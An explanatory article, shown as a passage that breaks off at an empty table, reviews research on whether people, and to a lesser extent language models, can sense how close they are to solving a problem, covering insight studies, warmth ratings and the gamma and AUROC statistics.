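# Feeling of warmth: whether people and language models know when they are close to a solution

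## What a feeling of warmth is and how it is measured

A feeling of warmth is a problem solver's sense of how close they are to a solution. The name recalls the children's game in which players say "warmer" or "colder" to guide a searcher to a hidden object. Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked people to rate this feeling as they work, mostly on short puzzles. More recently, computer scientists have looked for something comparable in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A solver with a reliable sense of warmth could use it to decide whether to carry on, try another approach or give up.

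In a remote associates problem, the solver sees three words, such as power, shoe and radish, and looks for a fourth that makes a compound with each of them. The answer here is horse, which gives horsepower, horseshoe and horseradish. Psychologists call the associates remote because the linking word is seldom the first thing any of the three brings to mind. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) gives this example and notes that close associations, such as power outage, often lead the solver into a dead end. Ten seconds in, a solver who has thought only of "outage" and "shoelace" might know that they are usually good at word puzzles, or might feel that an answer is about to come to them. They might also have no such feeling and still say "horse" a second later.

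### Before, during and after

Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that people can judge their own performance before, during or after a task. A feeling of knowing is a judgement, made before solving, of how likely one is to succeed. A feeling of warmth comes during solving. Confidence is a judgement, made after answering, of how likely the answer is to be right.

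Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, measured both feeling of knowing and feeling of warmth in the same students. For feeling of knowing, each student arranged five unsolved problems on index cards in order, from the one they thought they were most likely to solve within four minutes to the one they thought they were least likely to solve. For warmth, the student drew a slash through a new three-centimetre line every 15 seconds while solving a problem. The left end of the line meant cold and the right end meant hot. In an earlier experiment, Metcalfe had asked people to write down numbers, but drawing a slash takes less attention away from the problem.

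Kizilirmak and colleagues gave 36 participants German remote associates problems, with up to 30 seconds for each. After six or seven seconds, and then about every five seconds, participants used a row of five on-screen boxes, shading from white (cold) to red (hot), to rate how close they felt to the solution.

Researchers usually look at how the ratings change as the solver works. Metcalfe and Wiebe scored this change in two ways because they could not decide which was better. "Differential warmth" is the last rating before the answer minus the first rating. "Angular warmth" also accounts for time, so a climb from cold to the middle of the scale counts as steeper if it took one minute than if it took two. Both measures need at least two ratings, which quick solutions don't provide. In *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, Laukkonen and Tangen (2018) gave students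 verbal puzzles and asked for warmth every ten seconds. Only 180 of 631 correct solutions came with two or more ratings, because the students solved the other puzzles too quickly.

An Aha experience, the reported feeling that a solution came suddenly and is obviously right, is different from a sudden jump in warmth. Researchers ask about it separately, once the solver has an answer, and the two measures agree only weakly. In Laukkonen and Tangen's data, solvers reported an insight about 76% of the time when their warmth had stayed flat and about 51% of the time when it had risen gradually. Problem by problem, the correlation between the measures was a negligible 0.08. As one explanation, Laukkonen and Tangen suggest that a person may make real progress on one approach and feel it, suddenly see that the approach is wrong, and solve the problem another way. People can also have an Aha experience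 about a wrong answer, which is called a false insight.

### Why a sense of warmth would be useful

In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon illustrated the value of such a signal with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need, on average, fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, there are still as many combinations, but a burglar can hear when each dial is right and so set them one at a time. This takes about fifty tries per dial, or about five hundred in total.

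Simon and his colleague Allen Newell built a theory of thinking around signals like this one. In the theory as it stood in 1970, which they describe in *Human Problem Solving*, a solver searches a "problem space", a set of possible states of knowledge joined by the moves that lead from one to another. These spaces are usually far too large to search in full, so the solver needs a way to pick promising moves. The simplest is a test of whether one is "getting warmer". For example, a climber in fog who always steps uphill will reach some summit without knowing how wide the mountain is.

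Their fuller version is means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present state with the goal, picks a move that could reduce the difference, makes it and compares again, keeping moves that bring the state nearer the goal. To get x alone in 3x + 4 = 19, for example, the solver subtracts 4 from both sides, leaving 3x = 15, then divides by 3, leaving x = 5. Metcalfe and Wiebe predicted from this account that if people choose moves by such comparisons, their warmth ratings should climb as they approach the solution. They credit the term "feeling of warmth" to an essay that Simon and Newell wrote with J. C. Shaw.

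The prediction depends on having a problem in which people can notice partial success, and power, shoe, radish is a poor candidate. "House" goes with power (powerhouse), but that gives no hint about what to try next, and "house" is no closer in meaning to "horse" than "outage" was. Insight problems, which people usually solve by seeing them in a new way rather than by a series of known steps, raise a similar difficulty. In one of Metcalfe and Wiebe's examples, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to say on which day they cover half of it. Somebody who calculates forwards from the first lily may feel busy and productive for some time, but thinking backwards from day 60 gives the answer, day 59, at once.

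Simon and Newell were aware of this. They discussed a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants and asked how to arrange the pairings so as to play the fewest matches. Searching through the possible draws is hopeless, but it is also unnecessary, because each match eliminates exactly one player and so every draw takes 108 matches. They conceded that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers to how people find the right representation of a problem. That leaves a gap in the case for trusting warmth, since a test of progress works inside one representation. If the representation is wrong, the solver can make steady progress by that test without getting closer to a solution.

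### Scoring a judgement

Researchers test whether a feeling is reliable by comparing it with results. For example, a solver might answer five problems and state after each one how likely the answer is to be right.

| Problem | Stated chance of being right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right |
| 2 | 80% | right |
| 3 | 70% | wrong |
| 4 | 60% | right |
| 5 | 40% | wrong |

Discrimination is how well the judgement ranks successes above failures. To measure it, pair each right answer with each wrong one, which gives three times two, or six, pairs. In five of them the right answer has the higher figure; statisticians call these pairs concordant. The exception is problem 4 against problem 3, where the wrong answer has the higher figure, so that pair is discordant. Psychologists usually summarise the count with a statistic called gamma:

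gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant) = (5 − 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.67

Gamma is 1 when every success outranks every failure, 0 when the ranking is no better than chance, and −1 when it is exactly backwards.

Machine-learning researchers usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. In this example it is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ratings would score 0.5 on average, and ratings that perfectly separated successes from failures would score 1.

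Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, prove that the two statistics carry the same information when no ratings tie. Without ties every pair is either concordant or discordant, so AUROC is the concordant share of the pairs and 1 − AUROC is the discordant share. Gamma is the concordant share minus the discordant share:

gamma = AUROC − (1 − AUROC) = 2 × AUROC − 1

and therefore AUROC = (gamma + 1) / 2. In the example, (0.67 + 1) / 2 gives 0.83 again.

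Gamma and AUROC no longer match when there are ties, because gamma ignores tied pairs while AUROC, as usually calculated, counts each as half a success. Higham and Higham illustrate this with invented data for one person who makes 50 predictions. With the predictions sorted into ten bands, gamma is 0.904, while AUROC is 0.94, which converts to a gamma of about 0.88. Sorting the same predictions into only two bands creates many more ties and raises gamma to 0.932, although the person is no better at predicting. A coarse scale can therefore inflate gamma, and warmth scales are often coarse.

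The conversion makes it possible to compare results from people and language models. Metcalfe and Wiebe found an average gamma of 0.40 between students' feeling-of-knowing rankings and their success on algebra problems, and 0.08 for insight problems. The students ranked problems by placing five cards in a line, which allows no ties, so these gammas convert to AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.54. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.745 for the scores a language model gave its own answers after solving, which converts to a gamma of roughly 0.49. The model was scoring finished answers, while the students were predicting their success before they began, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is better at judging itself. Both statistics require at least one success and one failure, so Metcalfe and Wiebe had to drop from the feeling-of-knowing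 analysis 25 of their 73 students, who had solved too few problems or all the algebra problems.

Calibration is a separate measure of how closely stated probabilities match the actual rate of success. The solver in the table was mildly overconfident, claiming 68% on average and getting 60% right. With more answers, researchers sort them into bands and check whether, say, the answers rated at about 80% were right about 80% of the time. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a person who gives every correct answer 90% and every error 80%, while getting only 60% right. She rates every correct answer above every error, but her probabilities are far too high. Conversely, if the solver in the table had said 60% all five times, the average would match the success rate exactly, but the ratings would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

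Discrimination matters most when a solver has to choose which answers to give. Higham and Higham point out that in an exam that penalises errors but not blanks, a candidate who can rank answers well will hold back the bad ones. Withholding an answer because it is too likely to be wrong is called abstention. Calibration helps the candidate decide where to set the cutoff for abstaining. A warmth rating marked as a slash on a line between cold and hot can't be checked for calibration, because halfway along the line does not mean a 50% chance of anything. Most warmth data can therefore show little more than whether the feeling rises when it should.

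### The equivalents in a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, which engineers train on text until it is good at predicting what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word and adding it to the text. Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which is a long stretch of working with false starts and corrections. The trace may not faithfully record the computation that led to the answer, even though it reads like a person thinking aloud.

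That computation runs through activations, the long lists of numbers that the network produces at each layer as it processes the text. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that read information from activations. To build a probe for warmth, a researcher could run a model on a few thousand problems, save the activations from partway through each trace, label them by whether the final answer was right, and train the classifier to predict the label. An AUROC well above 0.5 on new problems would mean that the activations contain information about whether the model will succeed, but it wouldn't show that the model uses that information. The probe may also have learned something less interesting, such as which problems are easy.

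In forced answering, the researcher cuts the reasoning trace short, perhaps a quarter of the way through, and makes the model answer at once. Repeating this at later points shows when the answer settles. The method needs no access to the inside of the network.

One can also ask a model for a progress report, which is its own statement of how far along a task is. This is the nearest equivalent to a student's slash on the line. But the report is also generated text, and models learn from text in which people often wrote "nearly there", with varying justification. Someone who gives a model a long task may have little else to judge its progress by, so progress reports bear on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check themselves.

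Studies of machine self-assessment have often asked models to rate themselves before and after solving a problem. Cao and colleagues, for instance, ask a model for a feeling of knowing, with a prompt that forbids any calculation, and then for a second score once it has answered. They call the second score a "judgment of learning", but it is confidence in the ordinary sense. Memory researchers normally use the term for a prediction, made while studying, of what one will later recall. Cao and colleagues do not ask for a rating during solving, which is when warmth would be measured.

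### Close to what?

The question "How close to the solution do you feel?" is ambiguous, because a person might reasonably rate how close they are to having any answer, right or wrong. Somebody who has thought of "powerhouse" and is about to say "house" is very close in that sense, even though the answer is wrong. This may be part of why Metcalfe, in her earlier experiment, saw warmth climb more gradually before wrong answers than before right ones. Forced answering measures this kind of closeness in a language model if the researcher checks each early answer against the model's own final one.

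Measuring closeness to the right answer requires an answer key. The researcher now checks the forced answers against the key, and the results can look quite different, because a model may settle early on a mistake or reach the right answer and then abandon it. If the right answer appears in the reasoning trace but the model gives another one, the error is called a verification failure.

A solver can have the right answer without good grounds for it. The grounds for "horse" are that horsepower, horseshoe and horseradish are all words. Someone who thinks of horsepower and answers "horse" without trying shoe or radish has made a lucky guess, a correct answer that the solver's reasoning does not support. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who performs a two-choice task purely at chance. Half of that person's answers are right, but only by luck, and the person could not tell them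 from the errors by introspection. A researcher who marks only final answers will count every lucky guess as a success, and gamma and AUROC will then be higher if the solver felt sure of it. Catching lucky guesses requires examining the reasoning as well, which takes a few seconds for three compound words but can take an expert days for a long proof.

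## The view that insight comes without warning

The psychologist Janet Metcalfe gave the best-known reasons for distrusting a feeling of warmth. In three papers from 1986 and 1987, the last with David Wiebe, she argued that people cannot feel an insight coming. They cannot predict which insight problems they will solve, and shortly before the answer arrives they feel about as far from it as when they started. People who did feel steadily warmer on an insight problem tended to get it wrong. Psychologists still rely on this work. Danek's *Metacognitive aspects of insight problem solving* cites the 1987 paper for the claim that solvers typically cannot monitor their progress towards an insight.

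### The studies of 1986

Metcalfe and Wiebe summarise both earlier studies. In one, Metcalfe asked people to rank insight problems by how likely they were to solve them. She also gave them trivia questions, such as the name of the villainous people who live underground in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, and had them rank the ones they couldn't answer by how likely they were to remember the answer on a later test. The trivia rankings predicted later memory well, but for the insight problems the correlation between predicted and actual success was not reliably different from zero.

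This might mean that insights are unpredictable, or only that it is harder to predict whether you will solve a puzzle than whether you will remember a fact. Someone who has read Wells may half remember the Morlocks, but has no memory of the answer to a puzzle they have never seen. Metcalfe and Wiebe accepted that the comparison could not show which explanation was right.

In the other study, Metcalfe collected warmth ratings. According to Laukkonen and Tangen, participants wrote down a number from 0 to 10 every 10 seconds, or every 15 seconds in a second experiment. On 78% of the insight problems and anagrams that people solved correctly, warmth rose by no more than one point over the whole solving period. Warmth rose more gradually before wrong answers, and Metcalfe titled her paper *Premonitions of insight predict impending error* after this result.

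Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, suggest that warmth rose before wrong answers because people were talking themselves into those answers. In the 1987 experiments, participants had to be completely sure of an answer before they gave it, so anyone with a mediocre idea had to either drop it or come to believe in it. One of the 1987 problems shows how this could happen. A man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90, and the solver must work out his profit. A solver might count $10 gained, $10 lost on buying the horse back and $10 gained again, which makes $10, and feel warmer with each check of the sum. The right answer is $20, because the man made $10 on each of two separate deals.

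If that explanation is right, the rise in warmth reflected people's willingness to settle for an answer. The same rise might also occur on routine problems, which the 1986 warmth study did not include for comparison.

### Insight problems against routine ones

Metcalfe and Wiebe compared insight problems with problems that people usually solve in steps. In their first experiment, 26 paid volunteers each worked on five problems of each kind. In one insight problem, a prisoner has a rope half as long as he needs to climb down from a tower, but he divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The solution is that he splits the rope lengthwise. The other problems included the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Nineteen volunteers gave usable warmth ratings.

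For each person, the researchers ranked the correctly solved problems by how much warmth had climbed before the answer. They used gamma to measure whether the step-by-step puzzles ranked higher than the insight problems. The average gamma was 0.26 when the measure took account of time and 0.23 when it did not. Leaving ties aside, the step-by-step puzzle had the bigger climb in about 62% or 63% of pairs made up of one solved problem of each kind.

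With only 19 people, an effect of this size could easily be chance. The usual check is a t value, which compares an average with its uncertainty. For 19 people, t must reach 2.10 to be significant at the 5% level, or 1.73 in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The printed values are 2.02 and 1.63. Metcalfe and Wiebe describe both results as significant, the second "by a one-tailed test", but 2.02 is significant only in a one-tailed test and 1.63 is not significant in either. The results are in the direction they predicted but would be poor evidence on their own.

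Their second experiment is much better. Seventy-three students worked on insight problems and on high-school algebra, such as factorising x² + 6x + 9, with up to four minutes for each problem. Thirty-nine gave usable warmth ratings. The average gammas were 0.35 and 0.32, with t values of 3.10 and 2.56, both above the two-tailed threshold of about 2.03. In the minute before a correct answer, warmth ratings rose gradually for algebra but rose little for insight problems.

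The evidence for flat warmth therefore comes mostly from 39 students, and it shows only a tendency. Warmth climbed more steeply on the algebra problem in about two-thirds of pairs and on the insight problem in the rest. Hedne and colleagues also suggest that the rule about being certain may have produced some of the climb on algebra, if students gradually convinced themselves of right answers too.

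### Predicting success beforehand

The same students had ranked the problems before trying them. Their rankings predicted success on algebra problems but hardly at all on insight problems, where gamma was 0.08. When the students gave probabilities instead of ranks, gamma for the insight problems was 0.15, and neither value is reliably different from chance. Going by the printed statistics, though, the true gamma for the rankings could plausibly be as high as 0.28, an AUROC of 0.64. The students may therefore have had a slight ability to foresee success on insight problems, but the data rule out a strong one.

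Students were also overconfident in their probability estimates. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems and solved 34%. For algebra, they expected to solve 73% and solved 55%. The gap was 25 percentage points for insight problems and 18 for algebra, but Metcalfe and Wiebe call the difference between these gaps "fairly weak" because it was significant only in a one-tailed test and might disappear on another scale.

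The insight problems may have all been about equally hard, so that nobody could have ranked them. To check, Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked the problems by the share of students who solved each one and used the same ranking to predict every student's results.

| Predictor | Insight: gamma | Insight: AUROC | Algebra: gamma | Algebra: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own ranking | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
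| Average difficulty | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

(The AUROCs in the second row are approximate, because problems with the same solution rate would tie.) The insight problems clearly differed in difficulty, but the students failed to see which were harder. They might have had private knowledge of their own strengths that a group average could not include, but if so, it did not help them enough. Metcalfe and Wiebe called the idea of such an advantage "overwhelmingly wrong in this experiment". Each student's own results made up only about 2% of the average.

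The comparison is a little unfair to the students, who had never seen how other people did on these problems. A teacher who had watched a hundred people attempt problems like the water-lily puzzle would presumably have ranked them better. Still, someone with both a feeling about a puzzle and a table of other people's success rates should rely on the table. The same question arises with language models, because an outsider may be able to predict a model's success better than the model can.

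### The same problems, with and without an Aha

Hedne and colleagues, including Metcalfe, point out that insight problems and algebra may also differ in difficulty, how engaging they are, how much prior knowledge they need and how many steps they take. A difference in warmth ratings between the two may therefore have causes other than insight. The number of steps seems especially important. A student who has to find three unknowns in algebra knows, on finding the second, that only one is left, but the prisoner's rope problem has no intermediate result to show how much remains.

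Researchers can avoid this by using a single set of problems and sorting the solutions by whether the solver had an Aha experience. Hedne and colleagues showed 51 Norwegian students 32 magic tricks, each in a 15-second video, and asked how the magician did them. In one trick, a ball vanishes and reappears under a cup. A viewer might suddenly realise that there are two balls, or might first notice that the magician never put the ball in his hand and reason from there. Students saw each video up to three times and rated warmth after each showing and each pause, on a bar running from blue to red.

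Students reported an Aha for 29% of the 971 solutions that the researchers kept. Only 212 of these had enough ratings for the warmth analysis, 50 with an Aha and 162 without. On a scale of 1 to 100, warmth ratings rose by an average of 2.9 points before the Aha solutions and 0.3 points before the others. Based on Metcalfe's earlier results, the researchers had expected a smaller rise before the Aha solutions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

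If the solutions are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about four points in the predicted direction to about nine points in the opposite direction. The study was therefore large enough to be informative, since that range is hard to reconcile with a large effect of the kind Metcalfe had described. The more striking result is that warmth stayed flat for the solutions without an Aha, when it should have climbed.

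The result calls for caution because the analysis seems to have mixed right and wrong answers, and Metcalfe had found that warmth behaves differently before each. Students could also answer with low confidence, so they did not need to convince themselves first. Hedne and colleagues suggest this is one reason the gradual climb in warmth disappeared. If they are right, the students in 1987 were partly rating how far they had convinced themselves.

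Kizilirmak and colleagues did find a difference between solutions with and without an Aha, using remote associates problems. For correct solutions that came after at least three warmth ratings, warmth rose from the third-last rating to the last by an average of 2.59 steps on a five-step scale when the solver then reported an Aha, and by 1.43 when the solver did not. The difference is large and very unlikely to be chance. Solutions with an Aha started slightly colder and ended hotter.

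They present this as support for sudden insight, and the curve can fairly be called sudden. But it differs from the curve Metcalfe reported, because her solvers were still cold at the last rating before the answer, while these solvers were already warm. If the Aha solutions were scored by differential warmth, as in 1987, they would count as the more gradual ones.

Timing may explain part of the conflict. Kizilirmak and colleagues asked for ratings about every five seconds, so the last rating could come just before the answer, when some solvers may already have had the word in mind, or nearly so. Hedne and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping the final rating from their main analysis, but they also found no difference when they included it. Kizilirmak and colleagues suggest other explanations. Their participants had an Aha far more often (76% of correct solutions), and the two teams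 described the experience differently. The Norwegian instructions mentioned only a solution that came out of nowhere, while the German ones also mentioned conviction, ease and pleasure.

The data are also sparse, since each person contributed an average of only four slow solutions without an Aha. Among problems solved after exactly four ratings, the two curves seemed to overlap completely.

Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about foresight in a similar way in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*. They gave 160 people Russian rebus puzzles, in which the layout of a word is part of the clue. For instance, "KNOW LEDGE" stands for a gap in one's knowledge. Participants rated each puzzle's difficulty within five seconds of seeing it. Puzzles they rated harder took longer to solve, but the link was weaker when the solution brought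 a stronger Aha.

This fits Metcalfe's view that insight is hard to foresee. However, Moroshkina and colleagues also think that people feel an Aha because a solution comes more easily than they expected. If so, choosing the solutions with the strongest Aha means choosing cases in which the early judgement was wrong, which would make early judgements look poor.

### Defining insight by warmth

Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that their criterion for an insight problem "was not well defined". They took problems that other authors had called insight problems and left out some that participants in the 1986 studies had described as needing to be ground out. They proposed instead that a problem counts as an insight problem for a particular person if that person's warmth stays flat and then jumps when the answer comes. The same puzzle could then be an insight problem for a beginner and routine for an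 expert, and that change might show how far someone had got in learning the subject.

If insight is defined by flat warmth, the claim that "insight comes without warning" is circular, and no experiment could count against it. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 1987 results, because Metcalfe and Wiebe listed the insight problems before anyone rated their warmth on them, and the ratings could have failed to match the list. But removing problems that people said had to be ground out still biases the list towards flat warmth, because those people were describing gradual progress.

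Laukkonen and Tangen reject the definition for a different reason. They argue that insight is above all an experience that includes surprise, relief and certainty, and that warmth ratings capture none of these. They recommend asking people directly whether they had an Aha moment and keeping warmth as a measure of perceived progress.

Laukkonen and Tangen's evidence is the near-zero correlation between the two measures. But solvers reported an insight 75.6% of the time after flat warmth and 50.8% after gradual warmth, which is hard to reconcile with that correlation. With about 180 solutions in all, these percentages imply at least 40 in each group. If each measure simply classes a solution as an insight or not, a 25-point gap between groups of that size should give a correlation of 0.2 or more. They don't explain the mismatch. The percentages suggest that flat warmth and an Aha are somewhat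 related, but far too weakly for one to define the other.

Aha ratings may also be a poor measure of insight. Gestalt psychologists, who studied insight in the early twentieth century, thought of it as restructuring, a sudden change in how the solver sees the problem. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, tested whether Aha ratings track such changes. They gave 377 students four puzzles that tend to lead people into a wrong first approach, including the triangle of circles from the 1987 list, which the solver has to turn upside down by moving three circles. If the ratings tracked restructuring, they should have been highest for students who started wrongly and had to think again. Instead, they were highest for students whose first move was already correct.

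So neither measure identifies restructuring reliably. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer an Aha from several cues, such as how quickly the answer came and how pleased they are to have it. They also list studies that traced the process by repeatedly asking people to rate how important different parts of a problem seemed. Some found that a sudden shift in the ratings went with a stronger Aha, but at least one found no relation.

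### Whether insight is a special process

Metcalfe's results describe what people feel, which does not establish that anything unusual happens in their thinking. Robert Weisberg has been the best-known sceptic on this point. In 1981 he and Joseph Alba argued that there was no evidence for insight as a distinct process. They had given people the clue that was supposed to make a problem solvable, and many still failed to solve it. If the problem required only a single flash of insight, the clue should have been enough. Weisberg later commented on Metcalfe's work in *Metacognition and insight during problem solving* (1992).

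Metcalfe and Wiebe agreed that no evidence had existed in 1981 and offered their own results as a start. On the failed clues, they repeated Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson's reply that a problem may need an insight and then a good deal of other work. They therefore tried to choose problems that required little beyond the insight, but they didn't always succeed. In one problem, a woman has four pieces of chain with three links each and wants to join them into a closed loop. Opening a link costs two cents, closing one costs three, and she has 15 cents. The insight is to take one piece apart completely and use its links as connectors, but the solver still has to see how the other three pieces fit together and check that opening and closing three links costs 15 cents.

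Warmth may stay flat because a solution has only one step, which leaves no halfway point at which to feel warm. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, found that one-step solutions to magic tricks felt more sudden than solutions with several steps, regardless of how hard the trick was or how long the solver took. The 1987 students may therefore have felt sudden insights simply because the researchers had chosen problems with as few steps as possible.

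Moroshkina and colleagues describe two rival theories of insight. In one, the mind works on the problem unconsciously, and the answer becomes conscious when it is ready. In the other, the solver works consciously throughout but has framed the problem badly, and so searches in the wrong place. Repeated failure eventually leads the solver to see the problem differently, and the answer is then a step or two away. Solvers would have no reason to feel warm while stuck on the wrong framing, and little time to feel warm after finding the right one. Both theories therefore predict flat warmth ratings, so the ratings can't be used to choose between them.

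Eye movements provide evidence about problem solving that does not depend on self-report. Bilalic et al. (2019), in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, recorded them while people worked on matchstick arithmetic, in which the solver corrects a false equation by moving a stick. Solvers often looked more and more at the crucial parts of the problem before they found the answer. The earlier this began, the less sudden the solution felt.

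This is evidence against the idea that nothing builds up before an insight. It also suggests that the feeling of suddenness is not arbitrary, since people whose attention turned to the right place later were more surprised. The claim that insight comes "without warning" therefore needs qualifying, because solvers may not feel that they are getting closer even when their eye movements show that they are.

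### What the ratings miss

Warmth ratings take time, so researchers can analyse only the slower solutions. Metcalfe and Wiebe kept students who correctly solved at least one insight problem and one algebra problem while giving at least three ratings on each. This excluded 34 of their 73 students, who either did not solve both kinds of problem or solved them too quickly to give enough ratings.

It is hard to say which way these exclusions bias the results. A student who sees the answer to the water-lily puzzle after 20 seconds may well have had a textbook insight, but the analysis leaves it out. Many other quick answers probably come from memory or a lucky first thought rather than insight. The exclusions don't explain the difference between algebra and insight problems, because the same rule applied to both, but they limit that finding to slow solutions by fairly capable people.

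Giving the ratings might also change the thinking they are meant to record. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, interrupted people during insight problems and asked some of them to describe their strategies. Those who described their strategies solved significantly fewer problems than those who did something unrelated during the interruption. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* reviews think-aloud studies and notes that speaking impaired solving by insight more than solving by analysis. Rating warmth might hinder insight in a similar way.

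Marking a line is much less demanding than describing a strategy. Kizilirmak and colleagues varied the time between ratings slightly so that people would not wait for the next one. Laukkonen and Tangen locked the screen until the participant responded, which seems more disruptive. They have since proposed having solvers squeeze a grip sensor harder as they feel closer to a solution. Neither these two teams nor Hedne and colleagues included a group that worked on the same problems without giving ratings, which would be the simplest way to find out how much the ratings interfere.

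Most of these analyses cover only problems that people went on to solve. This is a more serious limit for anyone hoping to use warmth as a guide, because someone in the middle of a problem doesn't know whether they will solve it. Kizilirmak and colleagues also plotted the ratings for problems that people failed to solve within the 30-second limit. Warmth rose slightly over six ratings but stayed between the two lowest points on the scale. For problems solved correctly with an Aha, ratings also started low and rose only in the last ten seconds or so. Until then, a solver who was about to succeed and one who was going to fail would have given much the same ratings, so giving up when a problem felt cold would mean abandoning many problems that would have been solved by insight.

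## The view that feelings do track solutions

Metcalfe and Wiebe gave their students only problems that had a solution. In ordinary life, people often have to decide whether a problem has a solution before they spend time on it. Kenneth Bowers, Glenn Regehr and colleagues (1990), in *Intuition in the Context of Discovery*, argued that people can sense that a solution exists before they can name it. Other psychologists have found that answers which come with an Aha experience, the feeling of insight at the end of solving a problem, are right more often than answers which don't.

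### Sensing that a solution exists

Bowers and colleagues showed people two sets of three words, or triads, at a time. One was a remote associates problem, such as playing, credit and report, where the answer is "card". The other, such as still, pages and music, had no common associate. People tried to find the linking word, and if they failed, they had to say which triad they thought had one. These choices were correct somewhat more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

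Someone who chose correctly in 60% of such pairs would have an AUROC of 0.60, or a gamma of 0.20. A feeling that accurate would help over hundreds of decisions but only a little with any one of them.

In a second task, people saw 15 clues one at a time, beginning with red, nut, bowl, loom and cup, and looked for a word that went with all of them (here, "fruit"). They wrote down a guess after each clue and marked any guess that seemed promising enough to count as a hunch. Hunches typically came around the tenth clue. Judges rated how closely each guess was associated with the answer, and these ratings rose before people found the answer.

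Bowers and colleagues took this as evidence that people approach a discovery gradually. But the average rise doesn't show that any one person's guesses improved steadily, because sudden improvements at different clues would also produce a gradual rise when averaged. Later guesses were also based on more clues.

Researchers now usually present one triad at a time and ask whether it is coherent, meaning that a fourth word links all three. Goat, pass and green are coherent because "mountain" goes with each, while spoon, lion and ticket have no such word. In *Personality, Stress, and Intuition*, people judged 136 triads, half of them coherent. In *On the Speed of Intuition*, Annette Bolte and Thomas Goschke (2005) gave people only about a second and a half to respond, which leaves little time for a deliberate search. Their judgements were better than chance, even on triads they could not solve.

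The usual explanation is that reading a word partly activates related words in memory. According to *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, activation from the three words of a coherent triad spreads automatically and converges on the concept they share, whereas activation from an incoherent triad fades. "Mountain" might therefore influence a person's judgement without being active enough for them to name it.

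Sascha Topolinski and Fritz Strack (2009), in *The Architecture of Intuition*, proposed that the half-active solution makes the three words slightly easier to process, which feels faintly pleasant, and that people take this feeling as a sign that the words belong together. If so, anything else that makes the words easier or more pleasant to read should also make them seem coherent, and Topolinski and Strack found that it did. People were responding to ease, which usually goes with coherence but can have other causes.

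### Whether a solution that exists feels near

A sense that a solution exists is different from a sense that it is near. "Mountain" links goat, pass and green from the moment the words appear, so there is no reason for a feeling of coherence to grow as the solver gets closer. A solver could be fairly sure after two seconds that an answer exists and still feel far from it for the next twenty.

That would reconcile much of Bowers's work with Metcalfe's. Metcalfe's students could have sensed from the start that a problem had a solution and still given flat warmth ratings. This sense would not have helped them rank the problems beforehand, because all the problems were solvable. Kizilirmak and colleagues' participants also worked only on solvable triads, and they gave low warmth ratings until shortly before the answer. If they sensed that the triads were coherent, it did not make them feel warm.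 A more direct test would be to mix incoherent triads into a warmth experiment and see whether people rate them colder than coherent ones from the start.

*Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes intuition, which is gradual and unspecific, from insight, which is sudden and has a definite content that the person can report. It also cites a 1996 experiment by Smith and Kounios in which people solving anagrams had little partial information to offer at intermediate stages. So, at least with anagrams, there may be little progress to feel.

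Bowers's clue task is harder to reconcile with Metcalfe's results, because people had hunches before they were certain. But each step of the task gave them a new clue, so someone with ten clues was better placed to find the answer than someone with three. The prisoner's rope problem, by contrast, gives the solver all the information at the start. The two sets of results are compatible if people can feel progress when a task breaks it into noticeable steps.

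A feeling of coherence could still help someone decide whether to start on a problem or drop it, if some of the problems have no solution. It would not help them judge how much longer to spend on one.

### Answers that arrive with an Aha

Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, gave people four kinds of puzzle: remote associates problems, anagrams, rebus puzzles and degraded pictures to identify. After each answer, people said whether they had reached it by insight or by analysis, meaning in deliberate steps. Insight answers were correct more often than analytic ones on all four kinds. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* reports that researchers have found the same advantage with magic tricks. Laukkonen and colleagues later calculated from Salvi's data that 92% of the insight answers were correct.

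Later experiments found much lower figures. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, analysed data from 459 students who had 30 seconds for each of 30 remote associates problems. They also attempted 30 problems in which three clues shared a category (glass, paper and aluminium are all recyclable) and 30 in which the clues pointed to a place on or near their campus. Threadgold, Marsh and Ball (2018), in *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*, tested 170 people online, also with a 30-second limit.

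| Problems | Source | Right when solved by insight | Right when solved by analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
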